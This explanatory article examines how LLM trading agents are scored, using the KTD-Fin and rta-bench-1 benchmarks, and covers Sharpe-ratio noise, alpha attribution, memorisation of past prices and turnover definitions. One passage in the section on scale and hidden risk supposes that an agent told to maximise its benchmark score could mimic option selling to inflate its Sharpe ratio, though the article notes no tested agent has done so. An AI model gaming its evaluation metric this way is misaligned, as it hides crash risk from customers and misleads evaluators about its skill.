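# Judging LLM trading agents by turnover, concentration, abstention and calibration as well as by returns

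## How an LLM trading agent places orders and how it is scored

A large language model (LLM) trading agent is a program that gives the model information about a market and an account, asks it what to buy and sell, and passes the answer to a broker or a simulator. Retail customers can already let such agents trade. Scalable Capital (2026), a Munich bank with more than a million customers, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 25 August. Customers must approve each trade before it executes, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money, according to Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*.

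In May, the US broker Robinhood (2026) let customers connect agents that can place orders without the customer's input on each one. In late September it began offering ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that these agents trade from a dedicated account, that customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time, and that approving each trade is optional. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* describes three levels of access across brokers: some agents can only read an account, some draft orders for the client to approve, and some trade on their own. When nobody approves each order, the agent's habits, such as how often it trades, how much it puts into one stock and how much cash it keeps, directly affect the customer's account.

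Published trading agents usually come with two figures from a backtest, a simulated run over past prices: the return and the Sharpe ratio, which measures the return relative to how much it fluctuates. Wang (2026) notes in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that many agents beat the market on those figures. Neither figure measures how much the agent traded, how much it put into one company, or how well its stated confidence matched its results (its calibration). Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the KTD-Fin benchmark, described in *From Knowing to Doing*, partly to fill that gap. It has ten models trade Chinese stocks and scores their behaviour and calibration as well as their returns.

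### One step of an agent

In each step, the harness (the software around the model) prompts the model for one decision. KTD-Fin has one step per trading day.

The harness first writes the state of the account into the prompt, chiefly its net asset value (NAV), which is the total value of its holdings and cash. An account with 600,000 yuan of stocks and 400,000 yuan of cash has a NAV of 1,000,000 yuan. An asset's weight is its share of NAV, so a holding of 100,000 yuan in that account has a weight of 10%, or 0.10. The KTD-Fin prompt also gives the current positions, the outcome of the previous orders, and the returns so far of the account and the stock index.

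The model gets market data through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that the harness answers. KTD-Fin offers six read-only tools, and the model can make up to 99 calls in a step. The tools return the general market context, a ranked list of stocks, the recent prices of one stock, a side-by-side comparison of several stocks, the current holdings, and a check of draft orders against the trading rules.

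Zhu and colleagues print one such step by Step-3.5-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Stepfun. The model asked for the market context and then for the 15 stocks with the highest return over the past 20 days. It compared candidates, sent a set of draft orders through the rule check, which found no violations, and submitted them. One of the orders looked like this:

| Field | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
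| Stock | asset_0001 | An alias that hides the company's name |
| Side | Buy | Buy or sell |
| Target weight | 0.10 | The weight the position should have after the trade |
| Confidence | 0.85 | A number from 0 to 1, the raw material of the calibration measures |
| Reason | Highest 20-day return (+33.6%), strong short-term momentum | Free text of at least ten characters |

An order can give a target weight or a number of shares, but not both. The target weight is the stock's final weight in the account, not the size of the purchase. If the account above already holds 4% of its NAV in a stock, a target of 10% means buying another 60,000 yuan of it.

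The last two fields hold the agent's stated reasons and confidence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of oversight methods, classes these as "a claim to test, not a record". The model itself wrote the 0.85 in the table, and testing it means checking whether orders marked 0.85 turn out right 85% of the time.

To make no trade, the model returns an empty list. Under the KTD-Fin prompt, holding cash is acceptable when the model finds no edge. If a reply breaks the required format, the harness requests another, and after repeated failures it leaves the portfolio unchanged. Zhu and colleagues give the limit as three retries in their text and two in their settings.

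Orders then fill at the next open, the first price of the next trading session, because a trader who needs the closing price to decide can rarely still buy at that price. Small price differences add up, and traders measure them in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so 5 basis points on 100,000 yuan is 50 yuan. Wang tested a rule that buys after good company news and sells short (bets on a fall) after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded at the close, but lost 6.7 basis points per trade when the backtest used each headline only from its publication time and traded at the next open.

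KTD-Fin charges 5 basis points on purchases and 15 on sales, with a minimum of 5 yuan per order. Buying 100,000 yuan of a stock and later selling it at the same price costs 200 yuan in fees (50 for the purchase and 150 for the sale), or 2 basis points of a NAV of 1,000,000 yuan. An agent that did this every trading day would lose about 5% of its NAV to fees in a year. The minimum raises the rate on very small orders, so the fee on a purchase of 2,000 yuan is 25 basis points.

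The simulator also applies Chinese market rules. The agent cannot sell a stock on the day it bought it. It also cannot buy a stock that opens at its upper daily price limit, which for most large companies is 10% above the previous close. Orders run in the sequence the model lists them, so a model that lists purchases before sales may run out of cash partway through. The harness logs rejected orders and continues with the rest.

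Agents in production follow much the same loop, but at different speeds and trading costs. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of agents that their own laboratory ran on cryptocurrency markets. In DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 customer-funded accounts traded real money for 21 days, and each agent chose to buy, sell or observe about every five minutes. In the later DXAP fleet, agents have ten tools and run at scheduled intervals of 15 minutes to four hours, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Each trade in DX Terminal Pro cost 2.3%, so buying and selling again cost about 4.6% of the amount traded, compared with 0.2% in KTD-Fin.

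### The financial terms

Scoring starts from the series of daily NAVs that the run leaves behind. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Change in NAV as a share of the starting NAV | From 1,000,000 to 1,100,000 yuan: +10% |
| Benchmark | A passive portfolio that serves as the yardstick | The index gained 6%, so the account beat it by 4 percentage points |
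| Maximum drawdown | Largest fall in NAV from a peak to a later low | From 1,200,000 to 900,000 yuan: −25% |
| Sharpe ratio | Average yearly return divided by its yearly volatility (standard deviation) | 12% a year with a volatility of 16%: 0.75 |
| Factor exposure | The part of a portfolio that moves with the whole market or with a style, such as buying recent winners | With a market exposure of 1.2, a 10% rise in the market brings a gain of 12% |
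| Alpha | The return left after factor exposures, the usual estimate of selection skill | The same portfolio gained 15%: alpha is 3 percentage points |

In AI research, "benchmark" also means a standard test for comparing models. KTD-Fin is a benchmark in this sense, and its financial benchmark is the CSI 300 index.

The Sharpe ratio normally uses the return above a safe interest rate, which KTD-Fin sets to zero. In practice, the ratio is calculated from daily returns and then annualized by multiplying it by the square root of 252, the conventional number of trading days in a year. A mean daily return of 0.05% with a standard deviation of 1% gives 0.05 × 15.87, or about 0.79. Trading costs can change the result a lot. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several LLM agents play the roles of a trading firm,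 that had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. None of the 14 published studies they checked fully met their criterion for reporting costs.

Wang estimates alpha with one regression per backtest, which relates the portfolio's daily return, minus the return on short-term US government debt, to four factors: the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning). Alpha is the part of the average return that these factors leave unexplained, and it depends on the choice of factors and on the method.

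Zhu and colleagues work from the single stocks upwards. For every trading day they split each stock's return as follows:

stock return = common return + sum of (style exposure × style return) + residual

The common return is the return that stocks in the index share that day. There are nine styles, including momentum, volatility and illiquidity. The portfolio's alpha for the day is the sum of its stocks' residuals, each multiplied by the stock's weight. Suppose the common return is 1.0%, a stock has a momentum exposure of 2, and momentum returns 0.3% per unit of exposure. Together these account for a return of 1.6%. If the stock rose 2.0%, the remaining 0.4% is its residual, and at a weight of 10% it adds 4 basis points to the portfolio's alpha.

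### The design of KTD-Fin

The models in KTD-Fin choose among the members of the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese stocks. They get prices, trading volumes and figures derived from these, but no news, company reports or analyst opinions. The main test covers 548 trading days, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Each run starts with 1,000,000 yuan, and the model can only bet on rising prices. It can hold anything from a single stock at full weight to all 300, so the later measures of concentration reflect the model's own choices.

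The ten models come from ten companies: Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax-M2.7, Step-3.5-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Several of the companies have since released newer models. All ten models had the same prompts, tools and trading rules. Zhu and colleagues ran each model several times and report the median run. Nine of the paper's ten authors list Stepfun as an affiliation, and Stepfun's model, Step-3.5-Flash, came sixth by return.

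A model may remember how a stock moved during a period covered by its training data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. KTD-Fin therefore relies on blinded runs, in which the prompt and every tool result use aliases instead of stock names and day numbers instead of dates.

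To test whether the masking worked, Zhu and colleagues gave the ten models 200 samples of the masked data and asked them to identify the stock and the date. No model's first guess named the right stock in more than 3.0% of cases, and none identified both the stock within five guesses and the date to within seven trading days in more than 1.5%. Dates alone were easier to identify. GLM-5.1 guessed the date to within seven trading days in 16.0% of cases, compared with 1.9% for random guesses, so a model may still be able to infer roughly which phase of the market it is trading in.

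Wang's own benchmark, rta-bench-1, is a useful second source because its setup is different. Six models trade 56 large US stocks during a rising market (2026), a falling one (2022), and a crash and rebound (2020), for 91 runs in all. The agents decide once every five trading days, receive news as well as prices, and may hold at most ten stocks. Wang runs each period both blinded and with real names.

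### The ten measures and the missing columns

Zhu and colleagues define ten measures in three families. They also record two more for diagnosis, which stand at the bottom of this table.

| Family | Measure | Meaning | In the main results table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns and risk | Total return | Change in NAV over the whole run | Yes |
| | Sharpe ratio | Return relative to its volatility | Yes |
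| | Maximum drawdown | Largest fall from a peak | Yes |
| | Information ratio | Return above the index, relative to the volatility of that gap | Yes |
| Behaviour | Turnover | Amount traded in a year relative to NAV | Yes |
| | Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) | Concentration of the holdings | Yes |
| | Cash ratio | Average share of NAV in cash | No |
| | Abstention rate | Share of steps without any order | No |
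| Reliability and calibration | Parse-failure rate | Share of submissions that still break the format after all retries | No |
| | Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between stated confidence and the share of orders that turn out right | Yes |
| Diagnosis only | Brier score | Mean squared gap between stated confidence and outcome | No |
| | Tool-validity rate | Share of tool calls that work | No |

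The main results table is supposed to hold the full panel of ten but has columns for only seven. Its other two columns give the return in excess of the index and the model's rank by alpha. The omission is awkward because it leaves out half of the behavioural family, and the paper's central argument is that agents need judging on how they earn their money. Two agents with the same turnover and HHI can differ widely in how much cash they hold, and the published columns don't show that difference. An appendix partly makes up for this with abstention rates for GPT-5.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7, but these come from ten short windows of about 43 trading days each, not from the main test.

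As of June 2026, the IDEAS catalogue of economics papers listed no revision of the paper by Zhu and colleagues. They announce a public release of the environment, the scripts and the full evaluation data but give no address, and no public repository seems to exist so far. Without the daily records, outsiders cannot calculate the missing figures, so most of the evidence on cash and abstention has to come from rta-bench-1 and from the agents in production.

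## Why return and the Sharpe ratio are not enough

In the main KTD-Fin test, Claude Opus 4.7 returned 58.8% and GPT-5.5 returned 61.3%, both with a Sharpe ratio of 0.98. But Claude traded more than twice as much relative to its net asset value, and GPT-5.5's holdings were about three times as concentrated, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Zhu and colleagues also rank Claude first of the ten models for stock selection and GPT-5.5 sixth.

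The case for looking beyond the two usual figures has four premises:

- One or two years of trading give only a rough estimate of an agent's return or Sharpe ratio.
- An agent can earn a good return from the market as a whole without choosing stocks well.
- In a backtest, the model may remember what happened next.
- The Sharpe ratio stays the same however much of the account is at risk.

Each premise invites an objection, and some of the objections are partly right.

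### Noise

A Sharpe ratio from a backtest is an estimate, because the agent traded only one stretch of history and another stretch would have given another number. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived how far such estimates stray. In the simplest case, each day's return is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the standard error of a daily Sharpe ratio is

standard error = √((1 + ½ × ratio²) / number of days)

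Daily Sharpe ratios are small (about 0.07 for an agent with an annual ratio of 1.1), so the squared term has little effect on the standard error. Annualizing multiplies both the ratio and its standard error by √252. The standard error of the annual ratio is therefore about 1 for one year of 252 trading days, and √(252/548), or about 0.68, for the 548 days of KTD-Fin.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. Doubao-Seed-2.0 had the highest Sharpe ratio of the ten models, 1.15, with an interval from about −0.2 to 2.5 (own calculation). Even after more than two years of trading, its true ratio could be zero. Wang resampled the daily returns of 26 leaderboard entries from rta-bench-1 and got a similar result. The 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio had a median width of 3.9, the same as the formula gives for one year.

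The five best models in KTD-Fin have Sharpe ratios between 0.89 and 1.15. They all traded the same market on the same days, so much of their luck was shared and cancels out in a comparison. If two agents' daily returns are independent, the standard error of the difference between their ratios is 0.96, but with a correlation of 0.8 it falls to 0.43. Even so, the correlation would have to be about 0.98 for the gap of 0.26 between the first and fifth models to be significant. Kimi-K2.6's ratio of −0.34 is 1.49 below Doubao's, and a correlation of 0.4 would be enough to make that gap significant (own calculations). Zhu and colleagues don't publish the correlations, but two portfolios drawn from the same index could easily reach 0.4. The data are therefore probably sufficient to distinguish a very poor agent from a good one, but not to rank the top five.

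The agent at the top of a leaderboard also tends to have been lucky. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) deals with the problem that the strategy with the highest observed ratio may not have the highest true one. If ten equally good agents traded for 548 days with independent returns, the best observed ratio would on average be about 1.0 above the true one. If the returns of every pair of agents had a correlation of 0.8, it would still be about 0.5 too high (own calculation).

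Returns also vary by chance because a language model samples its answers. Wang compared 54 pairs of runs with the same model and period but different random seeds, and their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. In a blinded run the seed also decides which stock gets which alias, but this doesn't seem to be the cause, since 24 reruns with an unchanged seed differed from the originals by 5.4 points. (Small changes to the code between those runs may have added to the gap.) For comparison, the average returns of the best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart. With this much variation between runs, telling apart two models whose true returns differ by one point would take about 160 runs of each (own calculation). KTD-Fin's main results table doesn't report the spread between runs.

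Annualizing the Sharpe ratio can add further error. Lo showed that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 is correct only under special conditions, and the same reasoning applies to daily ratios and √252. If good months tend to follow good months, gains and losses offset each other less over the year, so yearly volatility is higher than the rule assumes. Among the hedge funds Lo examined, the √12 rule overstated the annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%, and correcting the error changed the rankings dramatically.

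### Exposure to the market and to styles

The CSI 300 rose 36.9% during the KTD-Fin test, so an agent that bought almost any broad set of its stocks would have made money. To separate the market's contribution from the agent's, Zhu and colleagues run a separate regression for each trading day of the stocks' close-to-close returns on their style exposures, measured before the day begins and rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The intercept is the common return, the slopes are the style returns, and the residuals make up the part attributed to stock selection.

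The parts below are sums over the whole test, in percentage points, averaged over each model's runs. The last column gives the leaderboard return.

| Model | Common (market) | Styles | Selection (alpha) | Sum of parts | Leaderboard return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 51.8 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 | 85.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 | 53.3 | 61.0% |
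| MiniMax-M2.7 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 | 48.6 | 56.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 | 33.3 | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 | 61.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 23.4 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 | 18.6 | 1.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 | 5.1 | −3.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 | −24.2% |

Choosing stocks within their styles lowered the returns of nine of the ten models. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest return, 85.3%, but its stock selection contributed −0.7 points, so all of its gain came from the market and its styles. As a group, the models favoured styles that can be profitable for years and then stop being so. They leaned most towards stocks that had been rising within the trading day, with an average exposure of 1.06 standard deviations, and they held more volatile stocks than the 18 conventional machine-learning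 models that Zhu and colleagues trained for comparison.

The ranking by alpha is closer to the ranking by return than Zhu and colleagues suggest when they write that the two differ sharply. The rankings have a correlation of 0.83 (own calculation), and the last four models come in the same order in both. The ten agents had broadly similar exposures and differed mainly in selection, where the range is 78 points, so the order by return happens to be a fair guide to the order by alpha here. Return is a much worse guide to whether an agent has any skill. Six models made more than 20%, but only Claude has a selection part above zero, and even its 0.2 is no evidence of skill because the table has no standard errors.

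The parts of the return attribution don't add up to the leaderboard returns. For GPT-5.5 the gap is 24 points. Zhu and colleagues don't comment on it, but they define the two measures differently. The leaderboard compounds daily returns and shows the median run, while the attribution adds daily contributions and averages them over the runs. The attribution formula also uses close-to-close returns and leaves out fees, although the agents' orders fill at the open and incur fees.

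Compounding seems to explain most of the gap. A gain of 10% on each of two days adds up to 20% but compounds to 21%, and a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% adds up to zero but compounds to −1%. Sums should therefore come out lower than compounded returns for the strongest agents and higher for weak, volatile ones, and the table shows this pattern. A rough check is possible, because the return and the Sharpe ratio together determine the volatility:

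sum of daily returns = Sharpe ratio × volatility × years

sum of daily returns ≈ ln(1 + total return) + ½ × volatility² × years

For Qwen3.6-Plus, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.13 over 2.17 years, the two equations give a volatility of 29% and a sum of 71 points, close to the 70.3 in the table. They give 53 for Claude (51.8 in the table) and 52 for Doubao (53.3). For GPT-5.5 they give 55, but the table has 36.9 (own calculations). The 18-point gap may come from one or more bad runs, which would lower an average but not the median. In that case, part of GPT-5.5's drop from second by return to sixth by alpha comes from how the runs were combined.

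The same check suggests that the selection part includes trading fees. GLM-5.1, one of the busiest traders, paid roughly 20 points in fees over the test. Its leaderboard figures, which are net of fees, imply a sum of about 7, and its attribution sums to 5.1. If the attribution left out fees, that sum should be well above 20. An agent that trades a lot may therefore look worse at picking stocks than it is.

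### What rta-bench-1 adds

The KTD-Fin attribution covers a single rising market, so it needs to be checked against evidence from elsewhere. Wang tests agents in three periods. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, gained 12.1% in the 2026 period, lost 18.6% in the 2022 period, and gained 17.2% in the 2020 period after falling by a third within weeks. Each agent starts with $100,000, and its uninvested cash earns the return on short-term government debt. The prompt recommends no trading style, so differences between runs must come from the models and the market.

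The table shows averages over the blinded runs in the rally and in the falling market. Beta measures exposure to the market, and alpha is in percent a year. The three Claude models had one run per period, and the others had three to six.

| Model | 2026 return | Beta | Alpha | 2022 return | Beta | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | 0.35 | 3.5 | −3.7% | 0.29 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | 0.70 | −1.6 | −8.4% | 0.46 | −8.9 |
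| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | 0.59 | −1.2 | −5.3% | 0.58 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.59 | 1.8 | 0.4% | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 0.23 | −3.2 | 1.4% | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | 0.19 | −8.7 | −1.6% | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| SPY | 12.1% | | | −18.6% | | |

All six models beat SPY by at least ten points in 2022 because they held less stock. GPT-5.6 Luna beat it by 15 points that year even though its alpha was −3.0. In 2026, holding less stock left every model behind SPY.

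Wang found no significant alpha in any of the 91 runs. Each run covers only about a year, so the standard error of its annual alpha is typically 7.2 percentage points, and even a very good stock picker could miss significance. The average alpha over all runs is a stronger test, and it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, market and style exposures made up 78% of the return, with each component counted at its absolute value.

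Wang's regression assumes that an agent's exposures stay constant during a run, so badly timed moves into and out of cash can lower the alpha even when the choice of stocks was fine. This may have lowered the 2020 alphas of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were −8.4% and −9.2%.

Wang therefore added a test that needs no factor model. For each of the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales, he kept the day and the direction but swapped the stock for a random one from the same sector, and he repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill should on average rank at the 50th percentile among its own randomized versions. The 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile. Seven were above the 95th and six were below the 5th; chance alone would put four or five in each group. Wang also swapped every holding in the portfolios while keeping the weights. On average, the real returns ranked at the 48th percentile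 when the replacement stocks came from the same sector and at the 55th when they came from any sector.

The random versions control for a bias in the choice of stocks. Wang's list consists of today's 56 largest US companies, so nearly everything on it did well in the past. In 2020, holding all 56 in equal parts returned 40.1%, more than double SPY's return and more than any model's average. Twenty trading days after a purchase, the stocks the agents had bought were ahead of SPY by a statistically significant 1.01% on average. The stocks they had sold were also ahead, by 0.94%, so the lead on purchases doesn't show skill.

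KTD-Fin used larger models than Wang and gave them six research tools, but the parts of its returns that came from selection are no better. This is evidence against blaming the weaker results on Wang's use of small or mid-size models that make each decision in one reply, without tools. Customers may reasonably not care where a past gain came from, but the source matters when they choose an agent. An index fund supplies market exposure cheaply, and a customer who mistakes exposure for skill will be surprised when the market falls.

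### Memory and look-ahead

Many published backtests cover years that the model read about in training. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five well-known agent designs on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, and compared six months of 2021 with the second half of 2024. In the later period the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower. A change in the market's return can't explain drops this large, because the market returned 13.8% in the earlier period and 13.4% in the later one.

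The size of the fall is less certain than these figures suggest. By Lo's formula, the Sharpe ratio of a six-month backtest has a standard error of about 1.4, and five agents that share one model and one market are not five independent tests. But Li and colleagues also have more direct evidence. They put 2,000 questions about past prices and events to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3, and average accuracy was between 85% and 93% for every type of question. When they altered the market data that the agents received, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

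Remembering a period doesn't always help an agent trade it. GPT-5.6 Luna recalled 2022 well in Wang's test, yet its forecasts were no better when it knew which companies they concerned. Over 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw the real names earned 1.3 points more than in the blinded version, mostly because they held more stock. Some of the predictability in a backtest is also real rather than a product of memory. Ren and colleagues cite ChronoGPT-Instruct, a set of models each trained only on text published before a given year. A trading strategy based on it reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while two models without this restriction reached 1.53 and 1.76. By that comparison, at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was real.

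Testing only on dates after the training cutoff avoids the problem but leaves a short, noisy sample. Blinding allows longer tests. Neither the return nor the Sharpe ratio shows which of these precautions a backtest used.

### Scale and hidden risk

Suppose an agent keeps a fixed share of its account in stocks that return 12% a year with 16% volatility, and the rest in cash that earns no interest.

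| Share in stocks | Return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Loss if the stocks fall 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 16% | 0.75 | 40% |
| 50% | 6% | 8% | 0.75 | 20% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.75 | 4% |

An account with a share *w* in stocks has *w* times the return and *w* times the volatility of a fully invested one, so *w* cancels out in the Sharpe ratio. The same holds for an account that borrows to invest twice its value. If cash earns interest, the formula has to subtract the interest rate from the return before dividing. Otherwise, holding cash raises the ratio. At an interest rate of 2%, for example, the half-invested account returns 7% with a volatility of 8%, so its Sharpe ratio would be miscalculated as 0.88.

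The Sharpe ratio compares strategies independently of their size, which finance textbooks treat as an advantage because investors can then choose how much to put in. That works for a fund whose risk is steady and known, but an agent that decides every day how much cash to hold doesn't give its customer that choice. Anyone with both the return and the Sharpe ratio can calculate the volatility, as in the check on Qwen3.6-Plus. But a volatility of 15% can come from an account fully invested in stable stocks or from one that holds half its money in cash and the rest in volatile stocks, and the customer's next decision may depend on which it is.

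A fund manager can also raise the Sharpe ratio without any skill by selling options. An option seller collects a payment now and has to pay out if a price later moves beyond an agreed level. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) calculated how much a manager with no forecasting ability can raise the ratio this way. In their example, an index has an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 15%, the interest rate is 5%, and the Sharpe ratio is 0.63. Selling one type of option against the index, which gives up most of the gains above the agreed level, raises the ratio to 0.73. The highest ratio that any combination of options can reach is 0.75.

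The strategies with the highest Sharpe ratios earn modest, regular profits with an occasional crash. For example, an invented fund gains alternately 1.5% and 0.5% a month for 35 months, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 7. In the 36th month it loses 30%, and the ratio over the whole period falls to 0.1. Lo's formula can't reveal this risk beforehand, because it estimates the ratio's error from 35 months that contain no crash.

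Goetzmann and colleagues describe the case of Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. Part of its strategy was selling insurance against falls in US stock indices. Its manager promised 1% to 2% a month as long as markets were flat or rising, and said the fund could lose money only if the stocks behind the options fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

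The Sharpe ratio can also underrate a very good strategy, because it counts unusually large gains as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will do better, buys those and sells the others short. On data from 1981 to 1999, this strategy earned about 64% a year in a typical industry and never had a losing year. Yet its Sharpe ratio among utilities was barely above 2.5, because the gains varied from year to year.

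Agents in KTD-Fin and rta-bench-1 can't trade options, but they can imitate an option's payoff by trading the stock itself. *Performance maximization of actively managed funds* (Guasoni, Huberman and Wang, 2011) describes how rule-based trading does this. Selling a little whenever prices rise and buying back whenever they fall produces much the same payoff as holding the stock and selling options on it, and an agent that trades daily can do that with only stocks and cash. There is no evidence that any tested agent has tried this. However, the KTD-Fin prompt includes an instruction to maximize the benchmark score, and taking that instruction literally would give an agent a reason to find out what raises the score.

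In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), Goetzmann and colleagues found that gaming can substantially raise scores on popular performance measures, even when trading is expensive. They also showed that under certain conditions a measure exists that can't be gamed. It resembles the average utility, or satisfaction, that a cautious investor would get from each period's return, with large losses weighing more than equally large gains.

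### Would more data or alpha alone be enough?

More data would reduce the noise, but slowly. Distinguishing a Sharpe ratio of 1.15 from one of 0.89 would take about 23 years of trading if the two agents' returns had a correlation of 0.8, and about 114 years if they were independent (own calculation). Vendors replace their models far sooner. Extra runs of the same backtest average out the model's randomness, but not the luck of that particular market, because every run trades the same days. Going further back in history adds days that the model may have memorized. Other problems would remain however long the agents traded. Returns would still mix market exposure with selection, and a half-invested account would still have the same Sharpe ratio as a fully invested one.

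Alpha corrects for exposure, and Wang recommends publishing it with every return. Used alone, it would have the same problem with noise. With a standard error of 7.2% after one year, an agent that truly adds 2% a year would need about 50 years to show it at the usual level of significance (own calculation). Alpha also scales with the amount invested, so an agent can halve a negative alpha by holding half its account in cash.

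A positive alpha does not prove skill. Guasoni and colleagues showed that a manager with no predictive ability can still produce one by selling options on the benchmark or by trading more often than the evaluator records returns. When options are fairly priced, however, such an alpha is statistically weak, comes out negative almost half the time, and would take thousands of monthly observations to confirm. It becomes strong only when options are expensive relative to how much the market actually moves.

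Alpha leaves out most of what an account's owner would want to know. An account that holds the whole index has an expected alpha of zero, and so does one that puts everything into a single stock picked at random.

An agent's behavior is much easier to measure than its skill, because trades and holdings are on record and market luck affects them less. Wang compared six pairs of GPT-5.6 Luna runs, with and without a prompt rule to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or was falling. The rule's effect on return was unclear, with an interval from −19.4 to +4.5 points. But it lowered the share of the account held in stocks in all six pairs, by 30.3 points on average, with an interval from 24.6 to 36.2.

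## Turnover

Turnover is the amount an agent trades in a year relative to its NAV. Researchers and regulators calculate it in different ways, and some methods give a figure twice as high as others for the same trades. A turnover of 14 can mean that an agent replaced its whole portfolio 14 times in a year, or seven times.

### Two-way and one-way turnover

Zhu and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the weights at every step and scale the total to a year of 252 trading days:

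turnover = (252 / number of days) × sum of |new weight − old weight| over all stocks and days

This is two-way turnover, because selling one stock and buying another both count. Funds and regulators usually prefer one-way turnover. A US mutual fund takes its purchases or its sales, whichever are smaller, and divides them by the average value of its holdings. For the accounts of brokers' customers, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) counts only purchases and divides them by the average monthly investment. (FINRA is the body that oversees US brokers.)

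Suppose an account with a NAV of 1,000,000 yuan sells 40,000 yuan of stock A and uses the money to buy stock B.

| | Weight before | Weight after | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock A | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Stock B | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Two-way turnover | | | 8% |
| One-way turnover | | | 4% |

An agent that made a trade of this size every day would have an annual two-way turnover of about 20 (0.08 × 252) and a one-way turnover of about 10. In KTD-Fin, the fees for one such trade are 60 yuan for the sale and 20 yuan for the purchase, which total 0.8 basis points of NAV, or about 2% over a year of daily trades.

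Halving two-way turnover gives one-way turnover only if purchases and sales are about equal. At the start of a run, purchases exceed sales because the agent is investing its cash. Investing the whole account adds 1 to the sum of weight changes. This adds about 0.5 to annual turnover over the 548 days of the main KTD-Fin test, but 5.9 over a 43-day window (own calculation).

The length of a test therefore affects turnover. Zhu and colleagues also ran three of the models on ten short windows, where the median turnover of blinded GPT-5.5 was 29.9, compared with 14.4 in the main test. The corresponding figures were 33.7 and 14.2 for Doubao-Seed-2.0, and 73.5 and 31.8 for Claude Opus 4.7, although Claude's turnover in the short windows was 21.4 when it could see real names and dates. The initial purchases account for about five points of each gap. The rest may come from the choice of periods,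 or from agents rearranging a new portfolio more than an old one.

### Orders, holding periods and drift

Turnover measures the value of trades, not the number of orders. Selling 40,000 yuan of a stock in one order gives the same turnover as selling it in twenty orders of 2,000 yuan. An agent that places orders every day can therefore have low turnover if the orders are small.

Turnover does give a rough idea of how long an agent keeps its stocks. A fully invested account that replaces everything once a year sells 100% of its NAV and buys 100%, so its two-way turnover is 2 and its average holding period is 252 trading days. In general:

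average holding period in days ≈ 504 × invested share / two-way turnover

A fully invested account with Gemini-3.1-Pro's turnover of 101 replaces about a fifth of its portfolio on an average day, so it holds a stock for about five days on average. If half the account's NAV is in cash, the average holding period at the same turnover is only about two and a half days. Because the cash figures are missing, KTD-Fin's turnover column gives only an upper limit on the average holding period.

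The average holding period may also not match how long any stock was held. If 90% of an account's holdings never change and the other 10% are replaced every day, turnover is about 50 and the average holding period is ten days, even though each stock is held for either the whole run or one day.

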